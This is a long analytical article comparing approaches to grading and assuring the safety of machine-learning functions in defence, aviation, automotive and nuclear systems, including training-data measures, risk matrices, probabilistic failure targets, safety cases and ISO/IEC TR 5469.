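The names of the top two levels are confusing, since "most confident" involves less work than "highly confident". The headings on Nagy's slide also leave Task 10 out of levels 3 and 4, although the task lists below them include it. Nagy names the levels after confidence and does not tie them to the criticality index, so a programme still has to decide which level suits a function with an index of 1, presumably level 1.

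A flag can therefore lead to anywhere from four to 32 entries. At level 5, the developer grades the function, writes two justifications and discusses good practice, but does no testing specific to machine learning. The subsystem hazard analysis format appears only at levels 1 and 2. In 2021, Nagy and Sivapragasam recommended considering the interface questions for every AI Type function, so a programme that picks level 3 could skip work that the earlier version recommended.

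### Comparing importance with frequency

The *Training Set Alignment Test* (Task 5) checks whether the attributes that matter most in use are also the most common in the training data. Nagy sets out the following procedure for each class:

1. Choose a grading scale from 1 to *m*, where *m* is the top grade.
2. Ask the people who write the requirements to rank *n* attributes by their importance in use. Give the most important attribute the grade *m*, the next *m* − 1, and so on down to *m* − *n* + 1.
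3. Once the training set exists, count how often each attribute occurs in it. Grade the *n* most frequent attributes on the same scale, with *m* for the most frequent.
4. Compare the two sets of grades in a weighted calculation that produces a score out of 10.

Nagy compares the calculation to a matched filter, a signal-processing method that multiplies a signal by an expected pattern and adds up the results. The total is high when the signal's peaks line up with the pattern's.

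Suppose a developer ranks five features by their importance for recognising a face: eyes, nose, mouth, ears and hairline. The nose, ranked second, gets 4 out of 5 for importance. If the training pictures contain many variations of every other feature but few of the nose, the nose gets only 1 out of 5 for frequency. The developer can then collect more pictures with different noses before training the recogniser.

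In the published example, which draws on the mission planner's 17 attributes, the truck-loading class scores 8.3 out of 10. A year earlier, Nagy had reported 80% for the same class and recommended that programmes reject anything below 50%. In 2022 he suggested that 7.5 out of 10 might be a reasonable expectation. He offers no evidence that functions above either threshold make fewer errors than functions below it.

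The test can reveal a neglected attribute, but it has several limitations. Because it uses ranks, it doesn't measure how much more common one attribute is than another. If the most common attribute occurs in 90% of the examples, the top two get the same grades whether the second occurs in 89% or 5%. If it occurs in only 5%, the function may have too few examples of it to learn from.

The counts also don't measure whether the labels are correct. A picture of a stranger mislabelled as the recipient still contains eyes, a nose and a mouth, so it counts towards the score just as a correctly labelled picture does.

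Even with perfect labels, the function may not use an attribute that appears often. If the recipient always stands in front of a brick house in the synthetic pictures, the recogniser might learn to respond to bricks. Adding noses to the pictures would improve the alignment score but might not change this behaviour.

The 8.3 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The team ranked the attributes in its simulation plan, ran the simulations, and checked whether the resulting data matched the ranking. This is a useful way to check whether the simulator followed the plan, but not whether the plan matches real conditions. Nagy says that the plan must match the conditions of use, which somebody has to establish separately.

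### Ratios of primary to other attributes

For Task 6, Nagy divides the attributes into groups. *Primary* attributes are the ones the function relies on in normal conditions, and *secondary* attributes are a backup for when primary ones are unavailable. A programme can add further groups. The developer then calculates two ratios for each class:

σ = primary attributes ÷ all attributes

δ = primary instances ÷ all instances

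An *instance* is a single training example. It can contain both kinds of attribute, so a programme needs a rule for counting mixed instances before it calculates δ.

In the robots' program, the walking class has six primary attributes and four secondary ones, so σ is 0.6. If 2,400 of its 3,000 training instances counted as primary, δ would be 0.8. The developer would plot the point (0.6, 0.8) on a ten-by-ten grid that the programme has already coloured green, yellow and red. The colour determines what the developer must provide:

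- **Green:** evidence about the training data, including success rates and the alignment score.
- **Yellow:** all of the above, and an argument that the function can still handle the unexpected.
- **Red:** all of the above, and an explanation of how somebody or something will supervise the function when the unexpected happens.

Two of the programme's five classes were in green, two in yellow and one in red. A red result does not prohibit the function. The programme also decides where the colours go, so it matters that Nagy schedules the colouring for the requirements stage, before anyone knows where the points will fall.

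Nagy's guidelines call for more primary instances than secondary ones, but some for every group. Training only on complete primary data would give a classifier no examples of how to handle a failed sensor. Nagy counts 9,580 possible combinations of present and absent attributes across the five classes. His table contains addition errors, but the correct total is still above 9,000. With 15,000 samples, there would be fewer than two per combination on average, even before considering the different values each attribute could take. He reasonably concludes that developers have to set priorities.

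However, the ratios are an odd way for Nagy to measure quantity, because eight primary instances out of ten give the same δ as 8,000 out of 10,000. He separately recommends training on at least tens of thousands of variations, and a programme would need a minimum like this alongside the grid.

### Blanks and zeros

Task 9 prepares the function for gaps in its input. Nagy separates *missing data*, where the equipment has failed, from *sparse data*, where the equipment works but detects nothing. If a sensor reports a ship moving at 1,000 knots, the system should discard the reading and leave a blank. If a working radar finds no target, it normally records a zero.

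The difference matters for safety because a zero from a working obstacle sensor suggests that the path is clear, while a blank from a broken one gives no information about the path. The robots' software filtered out both, so the learning algorithm received no value in either case. This design may be acceptable for choosing a table of statistics, but it would be a poor one for avoiding pedestrians.

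The developer fills in four tables for each class:

1. The number of data sources, and of primary, secondary and other attributes, that will be available in use.
2. The share of training instances that contain each group of attributes.
3. The expected success rate with each mix, such as primary attributes only, or mostly secondary attributes with a few primary ones.
4. The number of training instances, to check that no class has far more than the others.

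Each table has one version for requirements, with an allowed margin, and another for actual results. The published tables use letters as placeholders for a programme's own numbers.

The table of success rates is probably the most useful for safety because it shows how often the function is correct. A classifier might be correct 95% of the time with all its primary attributes but only 60% of the time without them. The safety engineer needs to know about this weakness because sensors do fail, but an overall average would hide it if sensor failures were rare in the test data.

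Training on more variations may also have a drawback. Nagy gives the example of a phone that fails to recognise its owner in a headband. Training it on headbands makes the phone more convenient, but may also make it easier for somebody else to unlock. He asks developers to analyse this trade-off formally.

### Test data and the evidence for the tasks

A success rate is only as informative as the data used to calculate it. In Task 8, someone randomly sets aside test data before the developer sees it. Nagy bases this on *k-fold cross-validation*, in which a developer divides the data into *k* parts and trains the function *k* times, each time leaving out a different part for testing.

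A test set chosen at random from synthetic data has the same faults as the rest of the data. If the simulator produces unrealistic rain, the recogniser will be trained and tested on it, and could score well without any exposure to real rain. Nagy partly addresses this by suggesting that a programme might save all its real data for testing when they are scarce. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports a stricter rule in a Pentagon test manual, which requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data.

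The military has more guidance now than when the Navy researchers began. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, tells testers to check that they can build a workable test programme for each requirement, not just that the requirement is testable in principle. For example, "Recognise the recipient in any weather" might be testable in principle, but testers couldn't arrange every kind of weather. However, Courtney finds no joint standard for how much evidence is enough, and each military service still sets its own thresholds.

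The evidence for the fourteen tasks is thin. The published measurements come from one fictional program, and the team behind it created both the data and the measures. Nagy writes that the program "proved that quality and quantity of training data can be assessed". It showed that a team can calculate the alignment score and the ratios, but not that a better result makes a function safer.

The team could investigate this fairly easily with a simulator, by training one classifier on well-aligned data and another on the same amount of badly aligned data, then comparing their errors on independent test cases. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how many errors a score of 8.3 prevents. Two years later, Lange and colleagues, including Nagy, still described the testing and evaluation of machine learning as "not settled science".

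Nagy also accepts that an input nobody anticipated can still cause "radical, undesirable failures", even if the training data are realistic and the developer has planned for variations and gaps. He asks developers whether the system will have guard rails for such inputs.

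## The view that possible harm and degree of control decide

Some safety methods base the level of scrutiny on how a function could harm people and what would prevent its mistakes from causing an accident. They start from the idea that a guard rail limits the damage a function can do, however badly the developer trained it. Questions about training data come later, if at all.

A supermarket till that recognises fruit shows the appeal of this view. It may have been trained on drawings of oranges and photographs taken in June, in which case it would meet both of the Navy researchers' criteria. But the worst it can do is charge the wrong price, so nobody needs to spend a week analysing its training data.

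A neural network might control the safety interlock on an X-ray machine, reading ten on/off switches to decide whether the beam may come on. Ten switches have only 1,024 combinations, so the developer could record the correct answer for every one on a real machine. The data would involve no simulation and leave nothing out, so the function would score 0. But training reduces the average error, and a network that gets one combination wrong is still 99.9% accurate. That one error could turn on the beam while a technician is in the room, even though the data set was complete.

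The till is the weaker example, because the Navy researchers also score only the functions that could contribute to an accident. The interlock is a better example, although contrived. A sensible engineer would replace the network with a table of 1,024 rows, or at least run every combination and find the mistake within seconds. But the ordinary process, which applies to functions that score 0, requires neither step. Its most demanding tasks involve examining code, not the weights that contain the mistake.

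### Grading by matrix

The simplest way to let harm decide is to use MIL-STD-882E as it stands, with the same matrix for learned and handwritten functions.

A function gets a less strict grade if something independent of it can catch its mistakes. This relaxes the grade more when the worst accident is critical, such as a permanently injured hand, than when it is catastrophic, as with the delivery robots. In critical cases, each step away from full autonomy relaxes the index by one grade.

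*Interdependence analysis* is a way to search for these safeguards. The analyst breaks a job into small steps, lists who or what could perform each one, and then considers who could check the result, help or take over. Nagy and Miller applied it to the delivery robots' image recogniser. The safeguard can be a person or a conventional device, such as the robots' badge reader.

A check gives less protection if it fails at the same times as the function. Suppose the recogniser picks the wrong person in one delivery out of 100, and an operator catches nine of every ten mistakes. The package then reaches the wrong person once in 1,000 deliveries. But the recogniser may make most of its mistakes in heavy rain, when the operator can't see much either. If the operator catches only half of all mistakes, the rate rises to one in 200. The control category would be the same in both cases, because it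 depends on how the safeguards are arranged, not on the operator's error rate.

Reducing the analysis of a recogniser because there is a check on its output is reasonable if the check works, since the aim is to prevent accidents and a mistake that somebody catches doesn't cause one. It is still uncomfortable, because the recogniser itself is no better. The safety engineer also has to put some of the saved effort into testing the check.

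The US Army has planned to keep this kind of grading but change the criteria. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes the plans of an Aviation and Missile Command (AMCOM) safety office that works on certifying equipment as safe for soldiers. Mutuel warned that current safety requirements were "likely not adapted" to systems with AI. The office had begun to update its policy on software system safety, AMCOM Regulation 385-17. The update was to cover the criteria for severity, control and level of rigor, and how engineers assess defects and design changes.

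Mutuel doesn't give the new criteria, so the plan is hard to judge, but the briefing suggests why the control categories might need work. It sorts AI systems into six levels, from tools that extend a person's abilities to systems whose decisions nobody can override. The office expected to handle systems up to the fifth level, where a person can still override the machine. Under the present matrix, a fifth-level system that controls dangerous hardware could belong to category 1 or category 2, depending on whether the person has enough time to act.

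Mutuel also wants to supplement the usual hazard analyses with *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA). The analyst maps who or what gives commands to whom, and then considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe:

- Nobody gives the command when the situation needs it.
- Somebody or something gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or out of sequence.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

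STPA resembles the functional hazard analysis but focuses more on accidents in which nothing breaks. For example, a robot might correctly identify the recipient of a hazardous package but hand it over while a child is standing between them. Mutuel considers the technique only part of the solution.

The same briefing lists seven safety concerns that arise during the development of an AI system, including whether the requirements for training cover safety and whether training and testing are independent. So an office that grades functions by harm still asks about data, but later than the Navy researchers do.

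### The military standard's slow revision

A working group has been responsible for updating MIL-STD-882E since 2021. It first had to consider whether a non-government standard could replace MIL-STD-882E, because US law requires federal agencies to use such standards where that is lawful and practical. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reported that the group had identified 31 candidates and drawn up ten essential requirements. Only one candidate, from the engineering society SAE International, looked viable. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and gave too little guidance on hazards that involve hardware, software and people.

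The Department of Defense issued an amendment, Change 1, on 27 September 2023 to add the protection of civilians during military operations. Hales's list of the changes does not include machine learning.

By October 2024, the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps, which were meant to guide a fuller revision. According to DeLuca and Vega, the Air Force would prepare and publish revision F in increments if the Pentagon's standardisation council approved, and the group would then decide what to include in revision G. Mutuel listed AI and machine learning among the subjects for revision F. The Pentagon's engineering office, OUSD(R&E), also calls it "imperative" to develop system safety further so that it can deal with AI and autonomy.

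Revision E still seems to be the one in use. A commercial catalogue of standards lists the Air Force's Change 1 as the current version. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May for one of its test complexes, also refers to revision E. A programme that relies on the standard therefore appears to have the 2012 matrix but no official criteria for applying it to learned functions.

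### Numerical targets

Civil aviation connects harm with scrutiny more quantitatively. Safety engineers set a limit on how often each kind of failure may happen, and the limit gets stricter as the consequences get worse. They traditionally apply these limits only to hardware. Software gets a *development assurance level* instead, which determines how thoroughly developers must look for errors.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a learned component should have both. A trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so it doesn't fail at random as a worn pump does. But the inputs it meets do vary by chance. Its probability of failure is therefore the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong:

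P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every input x that the network gets wrong

Pai, who works at a NASA research centre, applies this to an aircraft system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A camera takes a series of pictures, and a neural network looks for the sign in each one. The requirements follow from the harm in five steps:

1. *Grade the failure.* Pilots are supposed to see the signs for themselves, so losing the warning counts as minor. Minor failures may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours.
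2. *Give the network its share.* Other parts can fail too. An analysis of the possible causes allows the learned component to miss a sign four times in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to two in 10,000, mainly because an average flight meets two signs.
3. *Count the chances to see the sign.* The aircraft may be taxiing at 30 knots, and the camera must pick up a sign from 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction and the braking use up about 66 of those metres. The camera has a little over a second left, which is enough for 12 pictures.
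4. *Set the miss rate.* Ordinary code confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 pictures. The question is how many pictures the network may get wrong.
5. *Set the amount of testing.* The developer needs enough test pictures to be confident of the miss rate.

The fourth step uses the binomial formula, which gives the probability of a certain number of successes in repeated independent trials. The system misses a sign if the network fails on seven or more pictures. If *p* is the chance of failing on one picture, then:

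P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* pictures out of 12. A miss rate of 0.124 per picture just meets the target of two in 10,000. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin, which gives about one missed sign in 20,000. In this design, a network that misses the sign in one picture out of ten is therefore good enough for an aircraft.

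The fifth step uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average measured on a sample is likely to be from the true average. The number of test pictures must be at least:

ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the largest acceptable chance that the gap exceeds ε. Pai sets δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. These values require 26,393 pictures. Halving ε would quadruple that number.

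This links harm to effort much more clearly than the matrix does. A safety engineer can see where each number came from and what would change if the pilots stopped watching for signs.

The weak point is the assumption that the 12 pictures are independent. They show the same sign, in the same light, within about a second. If glare hides the sign in one picture, it probably hides it in the next. In the worst case, the network would find a given sign in all 12 pictures or in none. A miss rate of 0.1 per picture would then mean missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

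Pai acknowledges that the pictures are not independent, but replies that the formula only sets the requirements, which testers must check with realistic sequences of pictures. This is a fair answer, because the requirements include the original target of two missed signs in 10,000 as well as the miss rate per picture. However, it makes testing harder, because testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the original target. A target 1,000 times stricter, for a failure with much worse consequences, would require about 15 million approaches.

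Pai also leaves out false alarms and unusual or degraded pictures, and says this makes the requirements too optimistic. The calculation assumes that the test pictures represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, so the origin of the data still matters. A developer could generate the required 26,393 pictures with a flight simulator in a day or two without meeting this condition.

### Argued safety cases

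A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. AMLAS, which the Navy researchers later combined with their fourteen tasks, is a method for writing a safety case for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages. Developers define the component's safety requirements, translate them into requirements for a model, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. They return to earlier stages when they find a problem.

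In the first stage, the requirements come from the hazards of the whole system and would be the same for any technology. Paterson and colleagues use a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. Engineers might start with the number of signs a careful human driver misses in 1,000 miles, then work out how many signs the car will meet and how many video frames it will have for each. The example ends up with three requirements:

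| Hazard | Requirement for the component |
|---|---|
| The car drives through a stop sign | Detect the sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres |
| The car stops for a sign that isn't there, and another car hits it from behind | Report a false sign in fewer than 1% of frames |
| The car obeys a sign meant for another road | Place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |

These figures make sense only together with the rest of the car. If a camera records 30 frames a second and 1% of them produce a false sign, a false sign would appear about every three seconds. The software that controls the brakes must therefore wait until several frames show the same sign.

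Machine learning enters in the second stage. Paterson and colleagues translate all three requirements into a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90, a common score for object detectors that combines missed objects, false detections and errors of position. A single score is convenient, but two detectors with the same score can make mistakes that affect safety differently, such as missing a stop sign or misplacing one. The AMLAS developers write that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety, and they require evidence that a model with the chosen score also meets the three original requirements.

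The detector must reach the same score in different conditions. The example lists four levels each for rain, fog and the angle of glare, and three each for background light, hidden signs and damaged signs, which makes 1,728 combinations. A developer who needs pictures for every combination will probably have to use synthetic ones for some, since real pictures of damaged signs in dense fog are hard to find.

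The developers set requirements for the data only in the third stage. The data must be relevant to the place of use, accurate, balanced and complete. If the developers use synthetic pictures, they have to argue that the pictures are relevant enough for the hazard in question, and an assessor can reject the argument. Synthetic pictures don't trigger extra work by themselves, although they would under the Navy score.

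The second example of a safety case comes from a report sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States. The report is not FAA policy. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, test an approach based on three *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering for software that existing standards don't fit:

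- *Intent:* the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want from the system.
- *Correctness:* the system meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity:* any part of the system that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

The hypothetical system keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after it lands. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate neural network. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A flight computer combines the estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

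Paul and colleagues assume that the system needs level A, the most demanding assurance level, because steering off the runway could be catastrophic. They assign this level both to a version in which a pilot can override the autopilot and to one with nobody in control. Under the military matrix, the first version might have received a less demanding level because a human can intervene. In aviation, a pilot can also affect the level, but only by making the likely outcome less severe, as in Pai's example.

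Innocuity is the hardest property to establish. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace each part to a requirement and remove whatever is left over, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. Even a well-trained network will sometimes give a wrong answer to a normal image, and neither the network nor the software around it can detect the error. Paul and colleagues treat any such answer as a failure if it could contribute to an accident, and they handle it outside the network. If all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight computer must report that the aircraft's position is unknown.

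This fits the harm-based view well, because the protection doesn't depend on knowing why a network went wrong. As written, though, the rule applies only when all three estimates disagree. If two networks made the same mistake, their estimates would agree and the announcement would not be made.

The data give some reason to worry about this. The network that Paul and colleagues use learned from 179,327 pictures made with a flight simulator. Its error score was 15.7 on night pictures, compared with between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, so three copies of it would all perform worst at night. The training pictures also came from a simulated camera on the right wing, so they didn't include the views from the nose and left wing. Paul and colleagues present the three-camera arrangement as a simple example to illustrate the idea, not as a finished design.

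### How much work, and which work

All of these methods face the objection that severity determines how much rigor a function needs but not which tasks will find faults in a trained model. The military matrix, for example, requires code analysis at index 1 even when the function is a neural network. Similarly, in the FAA-sponsored report, Paul and colleagues specify what developers must show at level A but not how to show it. They leave open how to calculate a model's probability of failure and how to test whether a data set represents the conditions of use.

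Defenders of the harm-based view can reply that the possible harm determines which errors to look for, as well as how much work to do. Pai derived a specific miss rate and number of test pictures from the danger of missing a runway sign. Paterson and colleagues derived a detection rate within 80 metres from the danger of driving through a stop sign. The Navy researchers' measures, such as the alignment score, are not tied to a particular harm in this way.

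The reply is good, but a second test is still needed. Pai's method and AMLAS both begin after someone has decided that the component uses machine learning. Without that decision, an engineer who knows only that a missed sign is dangerous has no reason to choose testing on 26,393 pictures over reviewing the code.

The Navy researchers avoid part of this dispute because they use both tests in sequence, first harm and control and then their score. The two views recommend different things in only two cases:

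| Worst outcome | Score of 0 | Score of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No accident | No extra analysis on either view | No extra analysis on either view |
| Minor accident | No extra analysis on either view | Navy researchers: extra analysis. Harm-based view: little or none |
| Severe accident | Navy researchers: ordinary tasks. Harm-based view: whatever tasks can find the fault | Extra analysis on both views |

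The disagreement about minor accidents may not cost much, since the lowest of Nagy's five levels includes only four tasks.

The X-ray interlock is an example of the other case, a score of 0 with a severe outcome. Nagy's 2022 version would probably address it by steering the developer towards ordinary code. If the developer kept the network anyway, the function would still be dangerous, but a score of 0 would give no reason to test it differently from handwritten code.

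## The view that the technology decides

On this view, a function needs extra analysis when the developer built it with a technique that existing methods cannot check, wherever the data came from. The X-ray interlock scored 0 because its data were real and complete. An engineer who asks how it was built would still flag it, because its mistake is in a set of weights that nobody can read.

### What the usual checks depend on

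The ordinary process relies on a written specification and a readable program. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated what happens when either is missing. They studied the 83 software methods in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, and judged whether each verification method (such as inspecting a design) and each testing method would still work. They gave "highly recommended" methods twice the weight of "recommended" ones.

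| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable function | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable function | 26% | 97% |

A tester can run a function that has no specification, but often can't tell what the right answer is. When the function isn't readable, reviewers lose three quarters of their methods, while testers lose very little.

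Salay and Czarnecki give no figure for a function that lacks both, such as a network that recognises pedestrians. It can't be higher than the lower figure in each column, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain. These are shares of methods, not of faults found, and they depend on the two researchers' judgement. None of them depends on where the training data came from, so a developer who replaced every synthetic picture with a photograph would not be able to use any more of the methods.

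Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing part of a missing specification with whatever rules people can agree on, such as that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. That rule applies to every tall object the car will meet, whereas even a million labelled photographs let the tester check the software only on those photographs.

Machine-learning software is also harder to repair than ordinary code. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, engineers can work out what a correction to ordinary code affects. But adding training pictures to correct one error in a network may change its behaviour on any input, and nobody can predict where new errors will appear. Adelard concludes that, except in the simplest applications, a component that uses AI can't currently match the reliability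 of conventional software. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, describes a gap between AI methods and accepted good practice that developers must fill with alternative safety arguments.

If these are the reasons the ordinary process fails, a screening test could check whether anybody can state the correct output for every input, and whether an engineer can read the finished function well enough to explain its outputs. A function that fails either check would need extra analysis. The interlock passes the first check but fails the second. Each of the schemes below covers part of this test, but none uses exactly these two checks.

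### A label and a gate

*Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) is a US Air Force advisory to the offices that manage its aircraft programmes. It defines *complex functions* as software that uses adaptive and learning algorithms to reach solutions, instead of following pre-programmed behaviour. It lists neural networks, machine learning and artificial intelligence as common types. Traditional flight software has a finite set of states, and its designers decide in advance how data and control will move through it.

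If a complex function supports a safety-critical function, the office should consult the Air Force's specialists early in development. Such designs typically don't meet all the verification expectations in the software section of the military's airworthiness handbook. The office may therefore need a special architecture and its own standards and ways to show compliance.

The advisory contains no score or list of tasks, so it is quick to apply and the specialists can take account of new methods. However, a programme manager can learn from it only whom to call, not how much work to budget for.

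Salay and Czarnecki proposed a stricter test for cars. Before development starts, someone must assess whether a programmed component could acceptably meet the safety requirement. If it could, the developer may not use machine learning. The Navy researchers only ask developers for a written reason for using machine learning.

The test is whether anybody can fully specify the requirement. Salay and Czarnecki argue that "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" fails because nobody can list everything that makes something a pedestrian. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" passes because a suitable combination of sensors, such as radar and laser scanners, can detect them with ordinary signal processing.

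A developer can sometimes use the second requirement in place of the first. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, so it may not need to recognise people. This doesn't work if a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose what to hit.

The gate was a proposal from two university researchers, and the car industry's standards have changed a lot since 2018. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that can't see into low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, followed in 2024 and includes a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, developers should start by deciding which parts ISO 26262 still covers and which need ISO/PAS 8800. That step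 also sorts by technology, but it is used to divide up the work, not to decide whether to use machine learning at all.

On 7 October 2026, ISO registered a project to expand the newer document into a series of standards, beginning with definitions in *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*.

### A grid of technology and use

The most detailed scheme comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report by two international standards bodies. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. The committee behind it sorts AI technology into three classes:

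- **Class I:** developers can build and review it with existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary safety properties.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of additional methods that would be.

The classes don't correspond to particular techniques. An engineer can treat a model as Class I if they set its values by hand, or if they analyse and verify the values after a program has learned them. Different parts of one component can also belong to different classes. The software libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

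The committee then combines the class with a *usage level*, which describes the AI's role in the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
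| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
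| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A learned route planner that sends a robot close to people more often would be at level C, because the emergency stop would have to act more often. Software that picks music for the same robot would be at level D if it ran in a separate compartment. Even Class III technology is acceptable at level D, and this is the only level at which the system may continue to learn after it enters service.

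The columns are more informative than the rows, since levels A1 to C all lead to the same three entries. The additional requirements are supposed to vary with the usage level, but TR 5469 doesn't specify them for each level, and it presents the table only as an example. Its later chapters review methods that a developer can choose from.

Some of those methods change the system around the AI. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists three arrangements from the draft. A conventional backup can take over when it detects danger, even if only to stop the machine. A supervisor can restrict the AI to actions known to be safe. If neither is possible, several learned components can vote. A good enough backup could also lower the usage level, because level C includes AI that adds protection but can fail without making the risk unacceptable.

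A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a British notice. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples, and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. BSI expects the series to cover all types of AI, with more detail on machine learning. Once there are requirements rather than only a report, a customer could write them into a contract.

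### Properties without a verdict

Adelard's report describes properties that make a component easier or harder to justify, but it doesn't sort components into classes. It leaves the decision to a safety case for the whole system.

One of these is the type of learning. Testers can compare the component's outputs with correct answers if the training data include them, but errors are harder to recognise if the component looks for patterns in unlabelled data. A model that another company has partly trained may perform better, but the buyer may not know what data it was trained on or whether it contains a hidden flaw.

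The report also covers the data, which should be relevant, trustworthy and sufficient. Adelard's consultants warn that even detailed simulators simplify reality, and that it is hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data. They share one of the Navy researchers' concerns, but treat it as one consideration among many.

The consultants separately grade autonomy by whether a system gives information, gives advice, exercises limited control (over a single motor, for example) or acts with full autonomy. They recommend developing assurance methods for the first three levels before attempting the fourth. The levels resemble the military's control categories, but the consultants consider how many different things the AI could do as well as who could stop it.

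### One obstacle detector under each scheme

TR 5469 contains an example useful for comparing the schemes. A robot carries materials around a warehouse, and cameras on its sides send pictures to a neural network, which estimates the distance to everything in them. Ordinary code turns these distances into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if something is too close.

Suppose the developer trained the network on pictures recorded in two warehouses, and that nothing else would stop the robot before it hit someone. The Air Force advisory applies only to air systems, so for that row, suppose the same detector is on a drone.

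| Scheme | Result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| USAF | Complex function supporting a safety-critical function | The programme office consults specialists early |
| Salay and Czarnecki | A programmed detector could probably do the job | The developer uses radar or laser scanners and ordinary code |
| TR 5469 | Usage level A1, Class II | The developer adds methods to cover the network |
| Adelard | Limited control, with a component that is hard to specify, read and test | The developer argues that the whole system can tolerate the network's errors |
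| Navy score | At least 1, for an incomplete sample | The developer starts on the Navy researchers' tasks |

Every scheme treats the detector as unusual, so the choice of scheme affects what happens next more than whether the detector is flagged. The gate has the most drastic effect because it applies to the requirement rather than to the component the developer has in mind. A developer who wants to keep the cameras would have to show that no acceptable programmed alternative exists.

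TR 5469 narrows the extra analysis the most. The network and its distance estimates need additional methods, but existing standards are enough for the code that builds the three-dimensional view and triggers the stop. A safety engineer who labelled the whole detector a complex function could spend time on extra analysis of code that doesn't need it.

The views differ on whether a change in the data matters. If the developer replaced the recorded pictures with simulated ones, the detector would definitely meet both of the Navy researchers' criteria, and Adelard's consultants would have more doubts about it. The Air Force label and the result of the gate would stay the same. The TR 5469 class probably would too, although the developer would have to explain how simulated warehouses relate to real ones.

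### Objections to sorting by technology

Lists of techniques go out of date. Adelard points out that people's idea of which tasks need intelligence changes as machines improve, and that good practice in AI development may soon be obsolete. An office that relied on the Air Force's list could miss a new technique with an unfamiliar name or flag an old one that engineers had since learned to check.

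Defenders can answer that a well-written scheme doesn't need a list. The TR 5469 classes depend on what engineers can check, so a network could move from Class III to Class II, or even to Class I, without any change to the definitions. But the same network may then get different classes in different years, so an assessor should record which methods justified the class.

A more serious problem with those classes is that Class II requires so little. In the warehouse example, the committee placed the network there because it could list available methods for each desired property. For instance, it listed test plans and stopping criteria agreed in advance as methods for establishing when testing is complete. These methods are sensible, but listing them doesn't show that they reduce the risk enough. Two assessors could disagree about whether a network belongs in Class II or Class III, and the class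 determines whether the network can be used in a safety function at all.

Another objection is to the word "non-deterministic", which the Air Force advisory applies to complex functions. Pai pointed out that a network that has stopped learning gives repeatable answers, and Adelard's consultants agree. TR 5469 describes such models as often deterministic even though their outputs seem random. Repeatable answers do not imply that a second round of training would produce the same network.

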